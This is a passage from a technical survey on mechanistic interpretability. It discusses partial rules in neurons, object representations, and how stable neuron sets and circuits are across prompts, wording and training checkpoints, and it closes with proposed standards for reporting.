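The neurons therefore have an effect that fits their rules. But in about two thirds of cases, the square kept more than a tenth of its original probability, and the model still almost always ranked the legal moves above the illegal ones. Singh and colleagues conclude that the model must have other ways of predicting these moves. The effects were also less specific when the researchers included the squares near the centre.

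For some steps in OthelloGPT, a set of heuristics can also be a correct algorithm. The exact rule for a legal move is a list of local patterns, any one of which is enough to make the move legal. A program that checked every line from every square would be a correct algorithm, and a transformer with a neuron for each pattern would carry out the same checks in parallel. Nikankin and colleagues make a similar point when they contrast arithmetic with Othello, where heuristics can be enough to predict legal moves reliably. The second-layer neuron is different because its rule for updating the board is usually but not always true.

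### Scenes generated from a blueprint

Othello's rules already existed, but Ferry, Ching and Kawai (2023) invented the concepts for their task in *Emergence and Function of Abstract Representations in Self-Supervised Transformers*. They began with a blueprint of ten objects, each a fixed arrangement of tokens, and combined these to build larger objects. A program then filled a board with a background token, placed one or more objects on it and hid some of the squares. A small transformer had to restore the hidden tokens without being given the blueprint or any labels.

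The same token can appear in several objects, so one token isn't enough to identify the object. Suppose a 3 is visible and the square beside it is hidden. If that square holds a 5 in one object and an 8 in another, the model has to use the other visible tokens to identify the object. The scenes therefore contain the main controls for word correlation: one token in several roles, and different tokens with the same role.

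The model had three layers and could restore boards it had not seen in training. In its intermediate layers, the vectors for different tokens temporarily moved close together when the tokens had the same meaning in the blueprint, such as belonging to the same object. Ferry and colleagues manipulated these shared representations and found them central to the model's predictions. They also report qualitative evidence that the model represents larger objects as combinations of their parts.

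The best-known result is a nearly one-to-one match between the features of the blueprint and a set of code words, not neurons. The code words come from a second design, in which an added network describes each board in a short "sentence" of them and the first network has to restore the whole board from that sentence alone. Training also penalised the use of too many words. Because the match was so close, the model was easy to steer by changing the code words. This is evidence that a model can organise what it learns around the right concepts, but the separate words are partly a product of the added network and the penalty.

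The experiment carries over to language only in part. It shows that predicting hidden tokens can be enough for a model to learn concepts that nobody has labelled. But ten objects fit easily into vectors with 64 entries, so the model has much less need for superposition than a language model. The researchers also kept information about position separate from the rest of the representation to make the model easier to read. And they could check each unit against every object in a generated scene. Language has no such complete blueprint, so a unit in a language model that matches none of the tested concepts might represent one that nobody had thought of testing.

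### Is a partial rule a building block?

The table applies the four requirements for a building block to an example from each task.

| Example | Concept beyond the word | Used as described | New content | Combines with other parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron for results from 150 to 180, Llama 3 8B (Nikankin and colleagues) | yes, many pairs of numbers | partly, shown for whole groups | not shown above 300 | yes, with other patterns |
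| Units group, Llama 3 8B (Baeumel and colleagues) | yes, the digit is not a separate token | partly, about half of swaps | yes, new sums | yes, but not the carry |
| Neurons for legal patterns, OthelloGPT (Singh and colleagues) | yes, many lists of moves | partly, other routes remain | yes, new games | yes, with other patterns |
| Shared object representations, small transformer (Ferry and colleagues) | yes, different tokens | yes | yes, new boards | yes, parts in larger objects |

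The fourth requirement allows a partial rule to count as a building block even though it doesn't solve the task. "The result is even" is true of 158 but doesn't determine the answer, just as a plural neuron can help to choose between "is" and "are" without supplying the rest of the sentence. A unit that reliably does a small part of a task is no less reusable than one that does a large part.

A more serious objection is that many of these rules fail on inputs they should cover. Nikankin and colleagues accepted an overlap of 60%, so a neuron labelled "150 to 180" may not respond to many of the subtractions with results in that range. One could say that the neuron has learned part of the table of sums, and that researchers have given that part a neat arithmetical name. On this view it fails the third requirement, because the concept doesn't explain why the neuron responds to one subtraction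 and not to another with the same result.

No neuron in a real language model meets a perfect standard, and the ablations did more harm where the rules apply than elsewhere. A rule with gaps can also be useful if other rules cover them. These are good reasons to count the neuron as part of the model's solution, but not to accept its label, because a researcher who used the label alone to predict the model's answer to a particular sum would sometimes be wrong.

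It is most reasonable to treat a partial rule as a building block for the range of inputs on which it works, and to include that range in its description. For the neuron in the table, this would mean reporting how many of the subtractions with results between 150 and 180 activate it, then testing it on numbers above 300, such as 526 − 368, and on problems written in words, such as "two hundred and twenty-six minus sixty-eight". If it fired on all of these, it would be responding to the size of the result, but if it fired only on the original grid of numbers, "150 to 180" would be the wrong description.

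## Whether the same neurons are found again

A researcher may find a set of neurons for a task, show that the model uses them, and still find a different set when repeating the work. What the difference means depends on what the researcher changed.

| What the researcher changes | What it suggests if different neurons turn up |
|---|---|
| The sample: new prompts from the same source | The list depends partly on luck, and more prompts or a less noisy score may help. |
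| The wording: the same task in differently built sentences | The neurons belong to one way of putting the task, and more prompts of the old kind will not help. |
| The training run: the same design and text, but new random starting weights | The choice of neurons is an accident of one run, though both models may compute the same thing. |
| The checkpoint: the same run, saved later | The finding has a date, and further training can make it out of date. |

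The studies below measure agreement either by IoU or by Wilam's overlap, which is the share of one set that is also in the other. Two sets of 100 units that share 80 have an IoU of 80/120 ≈ 0.67 and an overlap of 0.80.

### New prompts from the same source

Most of the evidence about prompts comes from circuits made of connections between attention heads and whole MLP layers. But searches for neurons follow the same steps. They score every unit on each prompt, average the scores, and keep the highest-scoring units. If many units have nearly equal scores around the cut-off, a small change in the averages will change many of the units that are kept.

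Méloux, Portet and Peyrard measured how noisy these scores are in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025). In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact effect across prompts was about half its average effect. When they estimated the effects from gradients, the standard deviation was often larger than the average. If the two are equal, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 10% of its value, so the order of two connections whose scores differ by less than that is largely due to chance.

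They then made 100 datasets for each task by randomly drawing from the original prompts, with repeats allowed (a bootstrap), and used each one to search for a circuit. The tasks were to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, to name a later year than the one given, and to work out which of two people receives an object. Across GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, the average IoU between two circuits for the same task was 0.56. It was 0.79 when a program generated new datasets and 0.80 when the prompts were paraphrased.

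These figures don't show that circuits change less when prompts are reworded than when the data is resampled. The researchers did not paraphrase the agreement prompts, so the averages cover different tasks. Two fresh datasets should also differ about as much as two bootstrap samples of the same size, so part of the gap probably has another cause, perhaps the size of the datasets.

The circuits also depended on the search settings. For the task about years, two settings gave circuits of 10 and 28 connections in the instruction-trained Llama. The two circuits shared only three connections (an IoU of 0.086), yet each disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts. For the other two tasks, the circuits in this model had between 3 and 25 connections and disagreed with it on 69% to 82% of prompts, so their instability is weak evidence about circuits that match the model well.

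Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average IoU over at least 100 bootstrap samples is above 0.8. Two circuits of equal size have an IoU of 0.8 when they share about 89% of their connections. They also acknowledge that the measure counts every connection equally, so changes among the less important connections could hide a stable core.

### Less noisy scores and certified circuits

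Better scoring can remove some of the noise. The method that Méloux and colleagues mainly tested moves the input from one prompt to a matched one in $K$ equal steps. At step $k$, let $a_k$ be a unit's activation and $g_k$ the gradient of the output with respect to it. The usual score and the alternative that Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose are

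$$\frac{a_K-a_0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1}-a_k).$$

Suppose the activation goes from 0 to 3 in the first step, where the gradient is 1, and from 3 to 4 in the second, where the gradient is 5. If the output depends only on this unit, and each gradient holds for its whole step, the output changes by $1\times3+5\times1=8$. The second score gives 8, but the first gives $2\times(1+5)=12$, because it uses the average change in activation, 2, for both steps. The score for knowledge neurons avoids this problem by moving the neuron's own activation in equal steps.

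To compare the two scores, Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and used each score to search for a circuit on each set. In GPT-2 and Pythia models, the circuits found with the new score were at least as consistent across the sets as those found with the old one, and often more consistent.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, keep the existing search but run it many times:

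1. Delete each prompt from the dataset with probability $p$, and run the search on what remains.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each connection appears in the circuit.
3. Keep a connection if the counts show, with high confidence, that it appears in more than a share $\tau$ of runs. Exclude it if it is absent from more than that share, and otherwise make no decision and leave it out.

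The method comes with a guarantee for up to $r$ edits, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one prompt:

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln(1.5-\tau)}{\ln p} \right\rfloor.$$

The formula holds because $r$ edits can change a connection's share of the runs by at most $1-p^r$. A share above $\tau$ stays above one half as long as $\tau-(1-p^r)\ge 0.5$. With $\tau=0.95$ and $p=0.99$, this holds for up to 59 edits. However, a share that falls from 0.96 to 0.60 is still above one half but no longer above $\tau$, so running the method on the edited prompts would leave the connection out. The guarantee covers only which way the majority of runs goes, which is weaker than guaranteeing that the whole circuit stays the same.

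Anani and colleagues tested three tasks in GPT-2 small, with 100 prompts for each search. On similar prompts, the certified and ordinary circuits were both perfectly accurate, but the certified ones had far fewer connections. For the task about years, they had 1% of all connections instead of 4%. On longer prompts with distracting clauses, the certified circuits were 91% accurate on the hardest task, compared with 85% for the ordinary ones. However, the researchers chose $\tau$ and $p$ separately for each test based on accuracy on that test, which favours their method.

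The largest guarantees also come from runs that each use very little data. With 100 prompts and $p=0.99$, a run keeps one prompt on average, and more than a third of runs would keep none. These guarantees don't cover rewording all the prompts either, because that counts as 100 edits, well above the limit of 59.

### Different wording

To study the effect of wording, Wu and colleagues built 1,000 prompts for each task from several sentence templates and identified a circuit for each prompt individually. For verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but hardly at all between groups. Circuits also depended on the template in the other two tasks and in Pythia-160M.

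This is a more serious problem than noise, because averaging over templates would only mix the circuits together. In one case, the researchers used a circuit from one prompt to push the model towards plural verbs on another prompt, and the model shifted towards singular verbs instead. Arora and colleagues' small neuron circuits for agreement passed their tests on new sentences, but those sentences used the same templates as the ones used to find the circuits.

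Sparse models don't clearly solve the problem. Wu and colleagues tested the weight-sparse models of Gao and colleagues on two coding tasks. As the number of nonzero weights fell, circuits for different templates overlapped more, but so did circuits for different tasks. For closing quotation marks, the two increases were similar. The model may therefore be reusing the same parts for everything, so the overlap between templates doesn't show that it found one procedure for each task.

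Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, since people can phrase a task in endlessly many ways. This doesn't follow from their results, because if the model uses only two circuits for the agreement templates, a few circuits might cover an unlimited number of sentences. Researchers could test this by adding new templates and checking whether the number of groups keeps growing. Until then, researchers who make claims about "the agreement neurons" should say which kinds of sentence they tested.

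Some apparent disagreements between prompts come from how the score is calculated. Suppose the model's preference for the right verb changes by 0.01 between two matched prompts and the circuit's changes by 0.21. The gap is only 0.20, but the circuit's error relative to the model is $0.20/0.01 = 20$. Wu and colleagues found that most extreme scores for single prompts arose this way.

### A code model whose neurons keep changing

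The same prompts can be run on a later checkpoint, so any change beyond the measurement noise comes from the model. In *Representational drift in a code model*, Wilam followed 169 Python constructs through 35 checkpoints of OpenCoder-1.5B, from 4.19 billion to 2.03 trillion training tokens. Wilam tested whether a construct's carrier set, the 5% of neurons that respond most to its role, becomes stable once the model has learned the construct. In neuroscience, representational drift means that an animal's behaviour stays the same while the neurons behind it change over days or weeks.

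For 16 of the constructs, Python's grammar largely determines what comes next at certain positions, such as the colon after `for x in y`. Wilam used the loss at these positions to measure how well the model had learned each construct. A loss of $L$ nats on a token means the model gave it a probability of $e^{-L}$, so a loss of 0.09 corresponds to a probability of about 0.91. Adding 0.40 nats multiplies the probability by $e^{-0.40}\approx0.67$.

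Wilam tracked 24 series of such losses. Between 4.19 billion and 84 billion tokens, or the first 4% of training, the loss fell in 15 of them. After that it was flat in 20, rose in 4 and fell in none. Wilam also removed each construct's current carriers at three checkpoints and compared the damage with that from removing random sets of the same size:

| | 4.19 billion tokens | 84 billion tokens | 2.03 trillion tokens |
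|---|---|---|---|
| Extra loss compared with random sets (median, nats) | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 95% interval | 0.02 to 0.14 | 0.03 to 0.66 | 0.10 to 0.70 |
| What that does to the token's probability | × 0.94 | × 0.78 | × 0.67 |
| Constructs whose carriers mattered more than every one of 320 random sets | 2 of 16 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 16 |

Wilam concludes that the model relies increasingly on the current carriers until the end of training. The evidence for an increase after 84 billion tokens is weak, because the last two intervals overlap heavily and the number of constructs in the bottom row stays at 8. The carriers are also probably more active at these positions than random neurons, which would exaggerate their importance at all three checkpoints.

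The carrier sets kept changing. At a single checkpoint, the sets found with two draws of prompts differ in about 16% of the carriers, so Wilam subtracted this noise from every comparison. After 84 billion tokens, the remaining change over 20,000 to 30,000 training steps (roughly 100 billion tokens) fell only from 40% of the set to 30%.

Wilam then removed the sets measured at 84 billion tokens from the fully trained model, by which point only 14% of their members were still carriers. Removing these old sets did 0.14 nats more damage than removing random ones, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.42, so a typical old set can't be distinguished from a random one. But for 4 of the 14 constructs tested, removing the old set did more damage than removing any of the random sets. If old sets were no better than random, the chance of this would be about 1 in 321 for each construct, so even one case would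 be surprising. Some old sets still matter, perhaps because of the members they share with the current ones.

### Could the test have missed a set that settled?

A rule that could never detect settling would also report that no construct settles, so Wilam tested the rule on measured series edited to make the carriers settle at a known date, either abruptly or gradually. The rule detected more than 99% of the abrupt cases at each of five dates between 84 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. It detected more than 99% of the gradual cases up to 500 billion tokens, but none at 1 trillion or later. In 338 unedited series, it never reported a false settling.

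The result for all 169 constructs rules out abrupt settling over most of training, but not gradual settling that began late. Wilam had predicted in writing that most carrier sets would settle, so wishful thinking is less likely to have shaped the result. However, Wilam changed the rule after seeing the data. Under the original rule, twelve constructs settled at the same date near the end of training, where the checkpoints being compared were closer together and so naturally looked more alike.

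Neurons that left a set returned to it 57% of the time, compared with 17% for similar neurons outside the set, and half of the absences lasted no more than 10,000 steps. But the old set never reassembled as a whole. Wilam suggests that each construct has a lasting pool of suitable neurons, and that training keeps selecting different neurons from it.

The favoured explanation is that many sets of neurons can do the same job and that noise in training moves the model among them. In a separate branch of training with a falling learning rate, the sets changed more slowly for all 169 constructs. The training data changed at the same time, so Wilam doesn't establish which change was responsible. Training one model twice on the same data, once with a constant learning rate and once with a falling one, would help to settle this.

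### Neurons and features that last

Other studies found more persistence. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* defines a neuron as universal if it has a close counterpart in another training run. Most universal neurons stayed universal at later checkpoints, including more than 90% of those in the last two layers. However, only 4.7% of neurons were universal at 100,000 training steps, and 5.7% at 300,000.

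Wilam argues that the two results don't conflict because one concerns neurons matched between models at widely spaced checkpoints, and the other concerns the neurons that carry a single construct, followed at short intervals. The spacing can't explain the difference, since longer gaps should make persistence harder to find. The kind of neuron is a better explanation, because many universal neurons respond to a single word, and Wilam's method subtracts the response to the word. Neurons that detect the word "for" may last while those that distinguish its roles change. One could test this with Wilam's data by following the neurons that respond equally to "for" whether or not it plays the role being studied.

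Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, studied learned features instead. They used crosscoders, a kind of SAE trained on several checkpoints at once, on the middle layer of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about a billion parameters. A crosscoder learns one list of features for all the checkpoints, but each feature has a separate direction at each checkpoint. The researchers estimated how much each feature contributed to verb agreement at each checkpoint, then divided each contribution by the feature's total. The table shows three features in Pythia.

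| Feature | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words containing "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |

The first two rows fit the researchers' view that models start with pieces of words and gradually build more general concepts. The third fits less neatly, because the feature mattered early, then much less, then more again. Bayazit and colleagues also found that activations in OLMo kept changing long after its accuracy on agreement had levelled off.

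According to Wilam, these results show that what the model makes available to later layers becomes stable, while the neurons that supply it do not. The design of a crosscoder supports this reading, because a feature can have a different direction at each checkpoint and so can persist even if the model represents it with different neurons. The near-perfect scores of Wilam's linear probes also fit, although they don't show what the model uses.

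A study of agreement by Yao and colleagues (2026), which Wilam describes, has the result that fits least easily. In Pythia models, the attention heads involved kept changing after accuracy had settled. But the number of neurons with high attribution scores fell from 555 to a few dozen, and most of those then stayed in the group. A carrier set contains 7,373 neurons, chosen by how they respond rather than by their effect on the output, so a small, lasting core could go unnoticed inside it. Wilam found the same continuing change with stricter and looser cut-offs, but even the smallest sets had 744 neurons. Researchers could look for a core by choosing perhaps 200 neurons for their effect at one checkpoint and removing the same 200 at later ones.

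The neurons that matter for facts may also change during training. Wilam cites a study of 906 facts in OLMo-7B by Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in which the 1% of neurons that mattered most overlapped by at most 10.2% between checkpoints tens of thousands of steps apart. But according to Wilam, earlier studies of such changes used widely spaced checkpoints and did not measure the noise, so it is unclear how much of the difference is real. Wilam measured the noise, but only in one training run and on generated Python code, and the loss and removal results cover only 16 constructs.

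### The neuron, the group or the role

Even if the drift is real, descriptions of individual neurons can still be useful. A released model has fixed weights, so an accurate description of one of its neurons stays accurate. Problems arise when developers train the model further and someone uses the old list of neurons to monitor or edit the new version. Wilam's removal results suggest that such a list can lose most of its usefulness even if the model behaves exactly as before.

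The pool of neurons that move in and out of a construct's carrier set is a poor candidate for a building block, even though it would explain why so many of them return. The pool overlaps too much with those of other constructs to look like a distinct part of the model. By the end of training, 89% of OpenCoder's neurons belonged to at least one construct's carrier set, and neurons that left one set usually joined another.

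On this view, the building block is a role, such as marking a `for` as the start of a loop, and the role stays the same even if the neurons that currently implement it change. But a role can become just another name for the behaviour. Saying that the model has a stable loop-marking role adds nothing to saying that it handles loops correctly, unless researchers can find the parts that play the role and show what happens without them.

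It therefore seems best to define a building block by its role and to require a method that finds its neurons afresh at each checkpoint, because a role whose neurons nobody can locate only describes what the model does. The neurons found should pass the same removal test each time. Wilam's method partly meets this standard. Removing the current carriers did more harm than removing random sets of neurons at all three checkpoints, though not for every construct.

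### What to report

In the paper on the profile method, Wilam proposes that a reading of neurons should state which inputs it covers, how much it varies when someone draws those inputs again, what checks it passed and how small a change it can detect. For the loop in OpenCoder, a minimal statement would look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | OpenCoder-1.5B, one training run |
| Checkpoint | after 2.03 trillion tokens |
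| Prompts | generated Python, with 720 prompts that use "for" in a loop and 720 that use it elsewhere in each draw |
| Noise | two draws share about 0.84 of the carriers, and two random sets would share 0.05 |
| Threshold | the 5% of neurons with the largest difference, or 7,373 |

For a circuit, the entry for prompts should list the sentence templates, and the entry for noise could give the average IoU over 100 bootstrap samples. The entry for the threshold also needs the result at a stricter cut-off, so readers can tell whether the finding depends on neurons that barely passed the original one.
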